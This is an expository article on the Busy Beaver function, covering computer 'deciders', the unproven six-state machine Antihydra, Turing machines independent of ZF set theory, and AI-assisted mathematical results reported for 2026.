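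There are 16.7 trillion possible tables with five states. Leaving out those that differ only in the names of their states, or in instructions the machine never reaches, reduces them to 181,385,789. A computer can settle the machines that halt by running them to the end. For the others, the group wrote "deciders", programs that each settle a large family of machines. Most deciders try to prove that a machine never halts by finding a set of situations (each a state, a tape and a position on it) that includes the starting situation but no halting one, and that the machine can never leave.

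All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, so simply running it would never have revealed the pattern. A contributor known as mxdys put the entire argument, including the list of machines, into the proof checker Coq.

In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate this proof for Lean, another proof checker, except for the parts about two of the thirteen machines. Those parts followed within two weeks, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly report on the field.

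The "Beeping Busy Beaver" function measures how long a machine can run before it stops using one of its states for good, even if it never halts. Determining whether a machine will ever do this is the same kind of problem as Turing's question about printing digits forever, so it is harder than the halting problem. In August 2026, a contributor called carrino used Claude to settle the last 290 undecided machines with four states, which proved that the function's value for four states is 32,779,478, according to that month's issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR*.

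### Machines with six states

With six states, some machines halt only if a statement nobody can settle is false. The best known is Antihydra, which the online group identified in June 2024. It corresponds to a simple rule for whole numbers: if x is even, replace it with 3x/2, and if x is odd, replace it with (3x − 1)/2. Starting from 8, the rule gives

8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, …

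Antihydra halts if, at some point, this sequence has contained more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. The first ten numbers include three odd ones and seven even ones. If odd and even numbers keep appearing about equally often, as they would by chance, the machine never halts. Blanchard and colleagues estimate the chance that it ever halts at less than one in 10 to the power of 224 million, but no one has proved that it doesn't. They describe Antihydra as one of the smallest open problems in mathematics. Its rule resembles the notoriously hard Collatz problem.

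Machines that do halt can be difficult too. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the best known lower bound for S(6), which mxdys found in June 2025. The bound is a tower of powers, 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 and so on. The number of 10s in this tower is itself a tower of 10s, and the number of 10s in that second tower is a tower of about eight 10s. No computer can simulate that many steps, so people have to prove that the machine halts.

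The number of undecided six-state machines, counting equivalent machines once, fell from 1,064 at the start of August 2026 to 608 by 30 October. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) calls the growing use of AI solvers a large factor in the faster progress. For instance, mxdys had a language model write dozens of proofs that Coq (now called Rocq) can check.

Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). They present this as continuing a tradition in the field, in which Brady's prediction about S(5) lasted 34 years before it failed. The machine Antihydra is a better reason for pessimism. Deciders and AI systems can settle the routine machines, but proving the value requires settling every machine, including about 20 that the group believes are as hard as serious problems in number theory. After a certain point, finding more values of S will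 take an essentially new method, as it does for the digits of Turing's uncomputable sequence.

### Where standard set theory stops

A particular set of axioms can be too weak to settle whether a machine halts, whatever methods people try. ZF is the standard theory of sets, and mathematicians can derive almost all of ordinary mathematics from it, sometimes with the axiom of choice added. We can build a Turing machine that lists every proof in ZF and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts, but ZF can't prove this, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't prove its own consistency. If the machine has n states, ZF also can't prove the value of S(n), since that value would determine whether the machine halts.

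The question is how many states such a machine needs. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, built the first explicit small one. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the records since then, including these:

| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Yedidia and Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
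| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov, with Claude for the checkable proof |

If ZF's axioms are sound, it can't settle S(n) for any n from 215 upwards. It can settle the values up to S(5), so the smallest n for which it can't settle S(n) is from 6 to 215. Aaronson has conjectured that this n is at most 20. Adding the axiom of choice makes no difference, because ZF can prove that a machine never halts whenever ZF with the axiom can.

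The AI systems in the table helped people make a known kind of machine smaller. This takes skill in programming and writing checkable proofs, but it doesn't change the boundary, a fixed number that nobody knows.

The boundary applies to people and AI systems alike if they rely on ZF alone, and both can adopt stronger axioms. A theory that includes the statement "ZF is consistent" proves that the 215-state machine never halts. But the stronger theory can't settle whether some other machine halts, and somebody has to judge whether the new axioms are true. Lucas faced the same difficulty when he needed to know that a system was consistent.

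### Famous open problems

There are also Turing machines that halt if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. Blanchard and colleagues mention one with 744 states, and in September 2026 Joseph Shunia published one with 120. In November 2026 AI systems helped to prove the hypothesis, so we now know that neither machine halts.

The Riemann hypothesis was one of many. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), an analysis by djbinder on the website LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a whole year was four.

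Undecidability did not rule out any of these results, because each problem is a single question, like Fermat's Last Theorem. An AI system would contradict the theorems of Church and Turing only if it had a method that always finished with the right answer for a whole undecidable family, such as all statements of first-order logic or all polynomial equations. Solving 32 or even 32,000 members of a family is not evidence of such a method.

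A program that lists every proof from the ZF axioms would eventually find any given one, but far too slowly to be useful. The advance AI systems made in 2026 was in speed. Their success doesn't show that P equals NP, since a method can find many important proofs quickly without finding every short proof quickly.

The analysis found no evidence that AI systems mainly do well where a fast search is enough, for instance by finding a counterexample to a conjecture. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results by people over the past decade.

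Some of the 68 remaining problems may be independent of the standard axioms, as the continuum hypothesis is. An AI system working from those axioms could not prove or refute such a statement, however capable it was, but it might prove that the statement is independent. Mathematicians accepted a proof of that kind as the resolution of the continuum hypothesis in 1963, though some are still looking for new axioms that would settle it.
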